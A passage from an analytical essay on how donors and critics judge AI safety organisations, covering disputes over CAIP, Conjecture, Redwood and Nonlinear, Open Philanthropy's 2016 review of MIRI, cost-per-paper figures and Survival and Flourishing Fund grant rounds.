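All five funders had turned CAIP down, and it had run out of money and stopped operating, so he had an obvious reason to think they judged badly. But he published their letters, so readers can check part of his case. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy but doubted its "political aptitudes", and said it had an especially high bar for groups that lobby. Longview wrote only that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Neither funder explained in its letter how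 CAIP compared with the groups that did get money.

The funders saw his article a week before he published it. Several corrected factual errors, but he said none of the corrections affected his main point. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had told him that no functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria". He answered with published scoring sheets from several foundations. If those foundations count as functional, this exchange supports the complaint that AI safety grantmakers know little about ordinary philanthropy.

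It is less clear how much a mainstream grantmaker could improve their decisions. CAIP's head had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where a funder can count the people who get a home. That experience would help someone check a budget or explain a refusal, but not judge a paper on AI control. In a later discussion about how hard it was to hire grantmakers, he suggested that experienced foundation staff assess budgets, staffing and targets, while part-time advisers assess the technical research. This is more practical than looking for people who can do both.

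Another commenter in a similar discussion thought that knowledge of AI safety mattered more when grantmakers help to create new organisations. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes this as a large part of the job. Grantmakers recruit founders, design funding programmes and advise the groups they fund. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That comes to between $17 million and $33 million each.

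Such work needs close contact with the field, but it creates another conflict of interest. A grantmaker who recruited a founder, helped plan the organisation and recommended its first grant will find it hard to admit two years later that the idea was bad. A colleague who had no part in the first grant could judge the renewal more fairly, but with so few grantmakers, a funder may not have a suitable colleague available.

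Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes preparing a BlueDot course on AI safety grantmaking and recruiting grantmakers to help develop it. The course could ease the shortage of grantmakers, but if only current grantmakers write it, newcomers will learn the habits that CAIP's head complained about.

Ties to a funder don't always help an applicant. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had worked at CAIP until February 2024, and the fund rejected CAIP the following month. According to CAIP's head, this manager thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that CAIP wasn't getting the results he wanted. The manager offered several times to put his objections in writing but never did. An applicant that doesn't know exactly what the funder believes can't correct a misunderstanding.

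The Survival and Flourishing Fund does better on this point because it shares anonymous comments from the people who recommend its grants and allows one round of follow-up questions.

### Omega's critique of Conjecture

Critics, unlike funders, usually have to work without access to internal documents. In June 2023 Omega published its critique of Conjecture, the for-profit company whose retrospective it had found incomplete. The most serious part was about the honesty of the chief executive, Connor Leahy.

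After its critique of Redwood, Omega admitted that a few outside readers would have caught some of its mistakes, so it sent Conjecture and a small group of experienced researchers a draft of its later critique. It also printed Conjecture's reply in full and explained what it had changed in response.

Readers could check some of the charges. In 2019, Leahy claimed to have reproduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2. His version was weaker than even the smallest GPT-2 model, and he publicly admitted his errors. Omega thought the episode showed a lack of care about accuracy, but called the attempt impressive for an undergraduate.

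Other charges depended on confidential sources. Omega reported that an experienced AI safety researcher remembered Leahy saying he would tell investors that Conjecture was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. Omega had also heard that Conjecture exaggerated its standing among AI safety researchers to government officials. It gave no further details, to protect its sources, and acknowledged that this made the charges hard for Conjecture to answer.

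Conjecture called the critique "a hit piece". It complained that it couldn't respond properly to private conversations when Omega had obscured the details, and that Omega had criticized Leahy's character by citing mistakes he had already admitted. It also claimed that most of the material came from its confidential discussions with possible funders in 2022. Omega answered that more than 90% came from public information and its own impressions. But Omega also removed a reference to one conversation and some figures about Conjecture's growth plans, so the complaint seems at least partly justified.

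The comments did not settle the argument about investors, and left outsiders with anonymous sources on both sides. One reader had asked current and former staff, who told him that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risks of AI. Omega replied that its sources had spoken to investors, or to Conjecture leaders who took part in the negotiations. It asked how close the reader's sources had been to those negotiations, and he said he couldn't share that.

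Both sets of statements may have been truthful. A founder can talk to investors about products and to researchers about safety without lying to either, if the company really plans to do both. The written pitch to investors would be better evidence than anyone's memory of what Leahy said. Someone both sides trusted could have compared the pitch with Omega's notes and reported whether they supported the charge, without naming the sources.

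Readers also argued about how much evidence a critic needs. The same reader thought Omega's original advice against working at Conjecture was far too confident for an outsider. Someone else replied that nobody would object to unexplained praise of Conjecture, so a warning with reasons shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. The first reader largely agreed, though he still disliked the wording. Omega softened its advice, saying it would generally recommend most other AI safety organisations above Conjecture.

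Equal standards make sense for career advice, because a young researcher can lose years by following a bad recommendation. They make less sense for an accusation of dishonesty, because a person may never recover from a charge that nobody will describe in enough detail to disprove, while a company can recover from a lukewarm review of its research.

### The Nonlinear dispute

Nonlinear was a small organisation that helped new AI safety projects get started. Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded it in 2021. According to *Practically a Book Review*, a long commentary on the dispute, Nonlinear also produced a podcast of Forum posts, ran prizes and made emergency grants to charities that lost money when FTX collapsed.

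On 6 September 2023 Ben Pace published the results of a 100-to-200-hour investigation into Nonlinear. Pace worked at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong. His main sources were two former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the founders, and Pace concluded that they depended unhealthily on their bosses for money, companionship and legal help. He reported that Nonlinear paid Chloe $1,000 a month plus rent, food and travel, and that she felt this was less than she had been promised. A former employee alleged that Woods had told her that her career in effective altruism "would be over with a few DMs" (private messages).

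Nonlinear said it disputed 85 of the post's claims, and it published its full answer three months later, on 12 December. In *Nonlinear's Evidence*, Woods (2023) wrote that the complaints came mostly from two of 21 employees, who had wanted more money and felt isolated or persecuted. She also questioned the credibility of one of them, who she said had accused 28 people of abuse. A commenter objected that Nonlinear had never had anywhere near 21 employees at once, so Woods was probably counting everyone who had ever worked there.

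Nonlinear's answer was about 15,000 words long, with a 58,000-word document of evidence attached. Reading both would take about five hours at an ordinary speed. One reader complained that Nonlinear had conceded almost nothing and had treated Chloe more unfairly than she had treated it. Another thought this complaint ignored how much evidence Nonlinear had gathered and how it felt to be the target of such accusations.

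Much of the argument was about whether Pace should have waited another week to publish. He had interviewed the founders beforehand, and they had asked for about another week to collect evidence. They also threatened to sue for libel if he didn't wait, but he published anyway.

In *Effective Aspersions*, TracingWoodgrains (2023) asked readers to imagine the New York Times treating effective altruism the same way, looking for everything negative it could find, paying hostile sources and not waiting for the other side's evidence. This was close to what Pace had done. He had warned readers that he had searched for negative information rather than a balanced picture, and he had paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each. Shortly before publication, someone outside Nonlinear had also given him messages that contradicted part of a story about whether anyone had fetched vegan food for Alice when she was ill.

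One of Pace's colleagues argued that Nonlinear could have used further requests to delay the post indefinitely. The colleague admitted being unsure that they had made the right decision. A critic replied that Nonlinear couldn't delay anything, because Pace alone decided when to publish.

The critic has the better argument. Pace could have set a final date and kept to it, and one more week would have been a short delay after such a long investigation. A week would have been enough to check simple factual claims, such as the one about the food, though not for Nonlinear to answer everything, since its full reply took three months. The threat to sue may have made the founders look as if they were trying to silence their critics, but it may also have been their only remaining way to make Pace wait.

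TracingWoodgrains then did something similar, publishing *Effective Aspersions* without first showing it to Pace or a colleague of his. The colleague said he could have disproved at least one or two of its claims. When people on Pace's side asked readers to wait a week or two for their evidence, a commenter pointed out that Nonlinear had once made the same request.

A donor can still learn something from the dispute without deciding whom to believe. Neither side denied that employees lived and travelled with their bosses and received much of their pay as food, rent and travel. One commenter thought the mistake came long before any of the contested events, and that employers shouldn't ask staff to live with them. This criticism of the management would be sound even if Nonlinear were right about all 85 claims.

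### What a fair procedure would look like

The three investigations handled the people they criticised in different ways:

| | Redwood | Conjecture | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Omega, anonymously | Omega, anonymously | Pace, under his own name |
| Main accusers | Unnamed | Unnamed | Two former employees, under pseudonyms |
| Chance to respond beforehand | Saw a draft | Saw a draft | Spoke to Pace but didn't get more time |
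| Published reply | Comment by the chief executive | Printed in the critique | Full answer after three months |

A critic who plans to publish serious charges should send the organisation every factual claim, because errors go unnoticed in a general conversation. The organisation can usually find the most important documents within a week or two. If it needs longer for a particular claim, it should say what evidence it expects to find, and the critic can leave that claim out until the evidence arrives. This would have addressed the fear of endless delay in the Nonlinear case.

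Corrections need as much care as the first version. Omega and Pace both listed their changes, which let readers see what had been wrong. But nine days after publishing, Pace announced in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that he didn't intend to do more work on the subject. When Nonlinear's evidence came out in December, nobody was responsible for going through it and revising the original claims one by one. A critic who can't do that work should arrange for someone else to do it.

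Anonymous authors need stricter rules than anonymous sources, because readers can't tell whether an author works for a rival or was once turned down for a job. In 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators began adding a warning to anonymous accusations, including a comment by someone who said they had worked at Redwood. The warning told readers how easy it is to create an anonymous account and post claims without corroboration. An author who wants to stay anonymous could tell the moderators about any conflicts of interest and let them publish a short description.

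Some readers of the Nonlinear dispute asked why Alice and Chloe stayed anonymous when the people they accused were named. A junior person can lose their next job because of what an employer finds by searching their name, which justifies protecting them. But as with the firings at Redwood, a critic can still tell readers how many people saw an event and whether messages from the time support the account.

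All this takes a lot of work. Omega spent at least 50 hours on its critique of Redwood and at least another ten answering comments, without pay. The effective altruism movement has its own team for hearing complaints about people and organisations, but a member of that team conceded, in a comment under Pace's closing post, that its role "is not always clear".

### The people who stay silent

Current staff and grantees are often the best witnesses, but they also have the most to lose by criticizing, because the field has a few dozen grantmakers. They may keep quiet even if nobody has threatened them.

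Two complaints about Open Philanthropy show the difference this makes. While trying to raise money, the AI safety group Apart Research wrote that it had been "somewhat unlucky with the depth of grant reviews". CAIP's head thought this was a very polite way of saying that Apart didn't know why it wasn't getting more money. His own complaint was much blunter, but CAIP had already stopped operating and had no grant to lose.

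Public criticism therefore comes disproportionately from people who have already left, failed or been turned down. They may be right, but they are more likely to be angry than the average insider. Someone who thinks an organisation is fairly good but has one serious fault has little reason to take the risk of criticising it publicly. Published accounts are therefore likely to be harsher than the typical insider's view, and some real problems will probably never appear in public.

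Paying sources, as Pace did, compensates them for some of the risk they take. But it can attract people who exaggerate, and it gives the accused an easy way to discredit those who don't. A funder could do more by routinely phoning people who have recently left an organisation before renewing its grant. The funder would hear moderate views as well as angry ones, and nobody would have to publish anything.

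For this to work, former staff have to trust whoever is calling. In 2023, someone who had left Redwood unhappily might well have hesitated to confide in Open Philanthropy, whose co-chief executive sat on Redwood's board. A funder with ties like these should ask someone who has none to make the calls and to say so at the start of each one.

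## What standards for judging effectiveness have been proposed?

Even well-informed evaluators with no ties to an organisation have to decide what counts as success. Donors and critics have proposed several standards since 2011, and two reasonable standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same organisation.

### Charity ratings

Charity Navigator, the best-known rating service in the United States, relies heavily on Form 990s. It gives higher ratings to charities that spend a large share of their money on programmes and have the usual safeguards, such as a mostly independent board, an outside audit, and written policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing.

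A checklist like this can expose weak financial controls. A donor using one in 2009 would have asked the Singularity Institute for an independent audit, which a reader later looked for and couldn't find. But a charity can quickly copy a whistleblowing policy from another charity's website, and the checklist doesn't show whether anyone follows the policy.

The programme share can discourage good management. Suppose a charity spends $500,000 a year, including $50,000 on management, and then hires a part-time bookkeeper for $25,000. Its management costs rise from 10% of spending to 14%, so it looks less efficient, even though the bookkeeper might prevent a theft several times larger than her salary.

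Readers can learn almost nothing about a nonprofit's research from its rating. MIRI could have earned a perfect score in 2019, when it was keeping most of its new results private and pursuing a line of work that it later said had largely failed.

### Karnofsky's tests

Karnofsky wanted evidence that a charity couldn't produce by filling in a form. He asked the Singularity Institute for endorsements from impressive people, achievements that outsiders would recognise, and goals it would agree to be measured by.

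According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, he would have changed his mind somewhat if Thiel and Kurzweil had publicly and specifically endorsed the institute's arguments and the importance of its theory of Friendly AI. Donating money or speaking at its conference wasn't enough. This rule is sensible because people support charities for many reasons.

Specific endorsements can still mislead. When Redwood launched, Christiano wrote that it had a good chance of significantly increasing the amount of useful applied alignment work over the next five to ten years. Soares ranked it among the very best places for alignment research using machine learning. Redwood's later work may well prove them right, but a donor who relied on their endorsements in 2021 wouldn't have expected the failed projects and layoffs that came before it. Christiano had also proposed one of Redwood's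 early projects and sat on its board. Many of the few people who know a new research group well enough to endorse it are its friends or advisers.

Karnofsky defined an impressive achievement as something that many people had tried to do and few had managed. The institute's staff explained that they had few such achievements partly because they kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Karnofsky understood this and still preferred to wait for results. That was reasonable for an outsider, but the test favours groups that finish pointless projects over those that abandon them.

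Goals are the easiest of the three to check. Karnofsky complained that a goal such as "publish more papers" was too vague. The institute could instead have promised to submit three papers to journals by December and to explain any shortfall, which anyone could then have checked. But managers who set their own goals can choose easy ones, and a team that discovers in March that its plan won't work has a reason to continue with it until December.

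### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

Donors can apply all these tests without understanding the research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was executive director, tried to judge MIRI's research directly. It asked for five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months. It wanted mostly work by newer staff, to see whether another recruit was likely to contribute much. This also reduced the risk that Christiano, one of the reviewers, would be judging work he had helped with.

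Four of the results were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being 7. The other result was about how a computer system could reason reliably about programs similar or identical to itself.

Open Philanthropy used four technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. It also commissioned reviews from computer science professors and a graduate student, whose names it kept private.

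| Result | Who assessed it | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that reason about programs like themselves | Two advisers and one outsider | The outsider found it technically impressive |
| An unfinished paper on "optimal predictors" | Two advisers and two outsiders | Very mixed |
| "Inductive coherence" | Two advisers and two outsiders | Difficult but unimpressive |
| Learning when feedback arrives after long delays | Two advisers and two outsiders | Difficult but unimpressive |
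| "Logical induction", not yet written up | Christiano and an Open Philanthropy programme officer | MIRI considered it better than its older work, but Open Philanthropy remained uncertain |

The programme officer, Daniel Dewey, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans. He, his colleagues and the advisers then met for a day and concluded that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

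They also doubted that the research would reduce the risks of AI much even if it succeeded. The advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning's rapid progress since then has strengthened this objection. A professor who reviewed a single proof could judge its difficulty but not whether it would make AI safer, so Open Philanthropy relied on its own advisers to judge the latter.

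MIRI had predicted before the review that, whether or not it had made real progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed unless they had much more time to talk to its researchers. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were very weak evidence that its research was bad. For a funder who thinks that research has a 50% chance of being good and that reviewers dislike bad research 90% of the time, a poor review lowers that chance only to 47% if reviewers also dislike good research 80% of the time. The chance falls to 18% if they dislike good research just 20% of the time.

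Nobody knew how often these reviewers missed good work. Open Philanthropy could have tested this by giving them unfamiliar papers from another small field, including a few that specialists there considered important.

In its response, MIRI (2016) argued that two of the papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. This is a fair objection, because a useful result can look minor until later work builds on it. But MIRI was still writing up logical induction, so most outsiders couldn't yet judge it. MIRI also called the criticisms generally reasonable, said it would need longer conversations to resolve some of them, and admitted that its explanations might have been weak.

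Open Philanthropy considered any grant to MIRI from nothing to $1.5 million a year defensible, and gave $500,000 for one year. A grant of $1.5 million would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave something because it wasn't sure of its verdict, and because Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field. Part of the grant was to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review.

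The verdict didn't limit MIRI's funding for long. Open Philanthropy (2017) called its next grant a renewal and an increase. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the amount it had turned down in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years, granted after an investigation by its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Expert review gave donors much better information about MIRI's papers than a rating could, but it didn't determine how much money MIRI should get.

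### Output for money

Omega judged Redwood by comparing its research with its funding, and found both the quantity and the quality of the research underwhelming. By March 2023 Redwood had received about $14 million for its own operations, and major conferences had accepted two of its papers, which works out to about $7 million per accepted paper.

The figure falls quickly when the calculation includes more of what Redwood did. Redwood hadn't spent all the money. Its tax returns show that it spent $15.1 million in 2021 and 2022. If two-thirds of that went to its own work, the same share as with its grants, it spent about $10.1 million on that work. It had also published a paper on why single neurons in an AI model respond to several unrelated things, and a report on testing explanations of how models work.

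It also trained people. Omega estimated that 25–30% of Redwood's spending went on expanding projects such as its REMIX programme too early. The last row below assumes that a quarter of the spending paid for training, which a donor would then have to judge separately:

| What the calculation includes | Cost | Papers and reports | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All money received for Redwood's own operations, conference papers only | $14.0 million | 2 | $7.0 million |
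| Only money spent by the end of 2022 | $10.1 million | 2 | $5.0 million |
| The same spending, with the other paper and the report | $10.1 million | 4 | $2.5 million |
| The same work, without the cost of training | $7.6 million | 4 | $1.9 million |

Even $1.9 million is a lot for a paper, but these averages treat every paper as equally valuable and expensive. Redwood's AI control paper, one of its best known, may have been one of its cheapest. It took four months, and three researchers each earning $250,000 a year would have cost $250,000 over that time, before computing and other expenses.

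Omega's comparison with universities is more useful than the cost per paper because it gives some idea of what else the money could have bought. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had 24 research staff and about $3 million a year, or $125,000 each. Redwood's $6.6 million a year comes to $440,000 for each of the 15 researchers it had at its peak. Sergey Levine's lab, also at Berkeley, published 30 papers in 2022 on a much smaller budget than Redwood's. Omega considered five of those papers comparable in quality to Redwood's, though less relevant to alignment.

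These figures support the claim that Redwood was expensive, although graduate students' low pay and university-funded professors explain part of the gap.

Omega also compared Redwood's best paper with two of the best by academic and independent researchers, and thought this was fair because it had picked the best work from both sides. But Redwood is a single group, and the other two papers were picked from the work of a very large number of researchers, many of whom wrote nothing as good. A fair comparison would include the unsuccessful work, because funders have to pay for that too.

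Omega thought that Redwood could have produced at least as much research, of equal quality, for $4–8 million over two years. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that most of Redwood's expected value came from the possibility that it would later produce more research per dollar. Redwood's later work supports him. But any young organisation can make this claim, and donors may have to wait years to find out whether it is true.

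An organisation can also improve its cost per paper without doing any more research, by publishing one result as three short papers.

### Telling a bad organisation from an unlucky one

Cost per paper also leaves out what would have happened without the organisation. Training programmes raise much the same problem, but a research group has no rejected applicants to compare against. A judge can instead ask how many other people were working on the same question. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when the funder believed few others were paying it much attention. If another group publishes the same result three months later, the first group's work probably made the result available only three months sooner. If no other group publishes it, the effect is harder to judge, since others may have avoided the problem because somebody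 was already working on it.

Open Philanthropy also defended *hits-based giving*, which means accepting that most grants may fail as long as a few succeed spectacularly. Investors in startups think similarly. A funder that gives $1 million to each of ten projects has done very well if one is worth $50 million, even if the other nine produce nothing. A funder that wanted nine successes out of ten would have to avoid the most ambitious projects.

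This doesn't justify every long shot. When Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in 2011, he mentioned people who thought the institute was worth funding even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. He rejected this as "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which the promise of an enormous reward makes a tiny probability seem worth paying for, and the staff agreed. A 10% chance of a hit is different because a funder that makes many such grants can eventually check its estimates.

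It is much harder to judge one organisation this way. Suppose each project at a good organisation has a 10% chance of being a hit, and each project at a bad one has a 2% chance. A donor starts out thinking that an organisation is equally likely to be good or bad, then watches its projects fail:

| Failures in a row | Chance of this at a good organisation | Chance of this at a bad organisation | Chance that this organisation is good |
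|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 40% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% | 30% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 15% |

At two projects a year, 20 failures would take ten years, and even then the donor couldn't be sure. A large funder would be easier to judge. If it made 100 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a hit, it should get about ten hits, and the chance of getting none would be less than 1 in 30,000. So it is fair to ask a hits-based funder to publish its predictions and count its successes, preferably with someone else deciding what counts as a success.

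Donors judging a single organisation can learn more from how its projects failed. A good team decides in advance what result would make it stop a project, and stops if it gets that result. It also explains the failure well enough for others to avoid repeating it, as Redwood tried to do after its first project. Different failures are less worrying than the same mistake repeated.

Funders could further reduce the influence of luck by asking experts to grade a project's plan before anyone knows the result. An organisation with no hits may deserve more time if its plans were excellent, but probably doesn't if they were poor.

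### Donor guides and grant rounds

Small donors can't commission reviews of this kind, but they can read someone else's recommendations. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who criticised OpenAI's terms for outside assessors under the name thezvi, rates organisations he thinks are worth funding. He helpfully gives separate ratings for his confidence in each organisation (high, medium or low) and roughly how much money it could use. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, gets his highest confidence level but needs no money for now.

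Mowshowitz says he had too little time to investigate every promising organisation for the guide and relied partly on rules of thumb. He leaves out groups he considers a poor use of extra money, but also groups he doesn't know or that asked not to be listed, so readers can't infer anything from a group's absence. He gave training programmes low priority, partly because he expected other people to fund them. His first two entries are his own think tank and blog, and he says he has a conflict of interest over his top choice, Lightcone.

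Mowshowitz also disagrees with much of what the other standards share. Karnofsky wanted organisations to test themselves regularly against goals that outsiders could check. Mowshowitz thinks that having to justify their work repeatedly distracts good people and pushes them towards projects that are easy to explain. He would give some of them money without conditions, and reward past successes. This makes sense for someone with a strong record whom the donor knows well, but it is much riskier when the donor has to guess who deserves that trust.

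Mowshowitz also objects to a common use of counterfactual reasoning, in which donors fund only work that would otherwise stop. An organisation can then attract money by putting its best project at risk, while one that protects its core work gets less. Donors could avoid this by considering an organisation's whole budget, not only what the next dollar would buy.

The guide draws on his experience as a *recommender*, or grant evaluator, for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund asks each recommender to estimate how valuable each extra sum of money would be to each applicant. Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar and anything more at 4, and the first $200,000 for group B at 6. With $200,000 to give away, the recommender would want each group to get $100,000. Another $100,000 would all go to B.

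The recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their numbers. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the fund distributed in 2025, similarly indicates how much he wants to rely on each recommender, and can make final changes. Mowshowitz writes that Tallinn set up the fund largely to have others make these decisions, so that people would stop lobbying him.

In 2025, twelve recommenders worked in three groups. Six were on the Main Track. Three each were on the Fairness and Freedom Tracks, whose recommenders focus on those values, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks*. The fund also averaged all twelve people's estimates to create an imaginary thirteenth recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much they disagreed:

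| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average recommender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| FAR.AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 | $548,000 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $289,000 |

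The totals alone don't show that GovAI received nothing from the Main Track. FAR.AI and GovAI received most of their money through the average recommender, probably because many people thought they were fairly good but few ranked them first. Publishing the split lets donors follow the group whose values are closest to their own.

The amounts are still a poor way to rank groups by quality. A recommender may give nothing to an excellent group that has plenty of money, and the process favoured applicants who accepted *matching pledges*, which pay out only if other donors give too. Matching pledges made up $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000. MIRI's figures are especially hard to interpret because Soares was one of the Main Track's recommenders.

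The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, well above the $10–20 million it had expected. The fund says a round usually takes six to eight months from announcement to results, so a group about to run out of money may not be able to wait. It can make smaller early grants, which partly solves this.

Mowshowitz sat on the grant round's Freedom Track, so a donor who finds the same organisation in his guide and on the fund's list may be counting his opinion twice.

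### The standards side by side

The last two columns of this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the organisation knows which standard donors will use:

| Standard | Evidence needed | Cost to the organisation | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity ratings | Tax return, audit and written policies | Low, apart from the audit | Easy |
| Endorsements | Specific public statements from people without close ties | Low | Fairly easy, through friends and advisers |
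| Recognisable achievements | Success at something many others have tried | High if the achievement is outside its main work | Hard |
| Public goals | Measurable targets with dates | Low | Easy if managers choose the targets |
| Expert review | The research itself, and reviewers who understand it | High in staff time | Hard if the reviewers choose what to read |
| Output for money | Spending, a full list of work and a fair comparison group | Low | Easy, by splitting up papers |
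| Counterfactual estimates | Evidence of what others would have done | Moderate | Easy if the organisation makes the estimate |
| Hits-based judgement | Many projects, with predictions made in advance | Low each year, but it takes many years | Fairly easy if the funder decides what counts as a hit |
| Donor guides | The author's knowledge, reasons and conflicts of interest | Low | Moderate, through contact with the author |
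| Grant rounds | An application and several evaluators' estimates | Moderate, with months of waiting | Harder than with a single evaluator |
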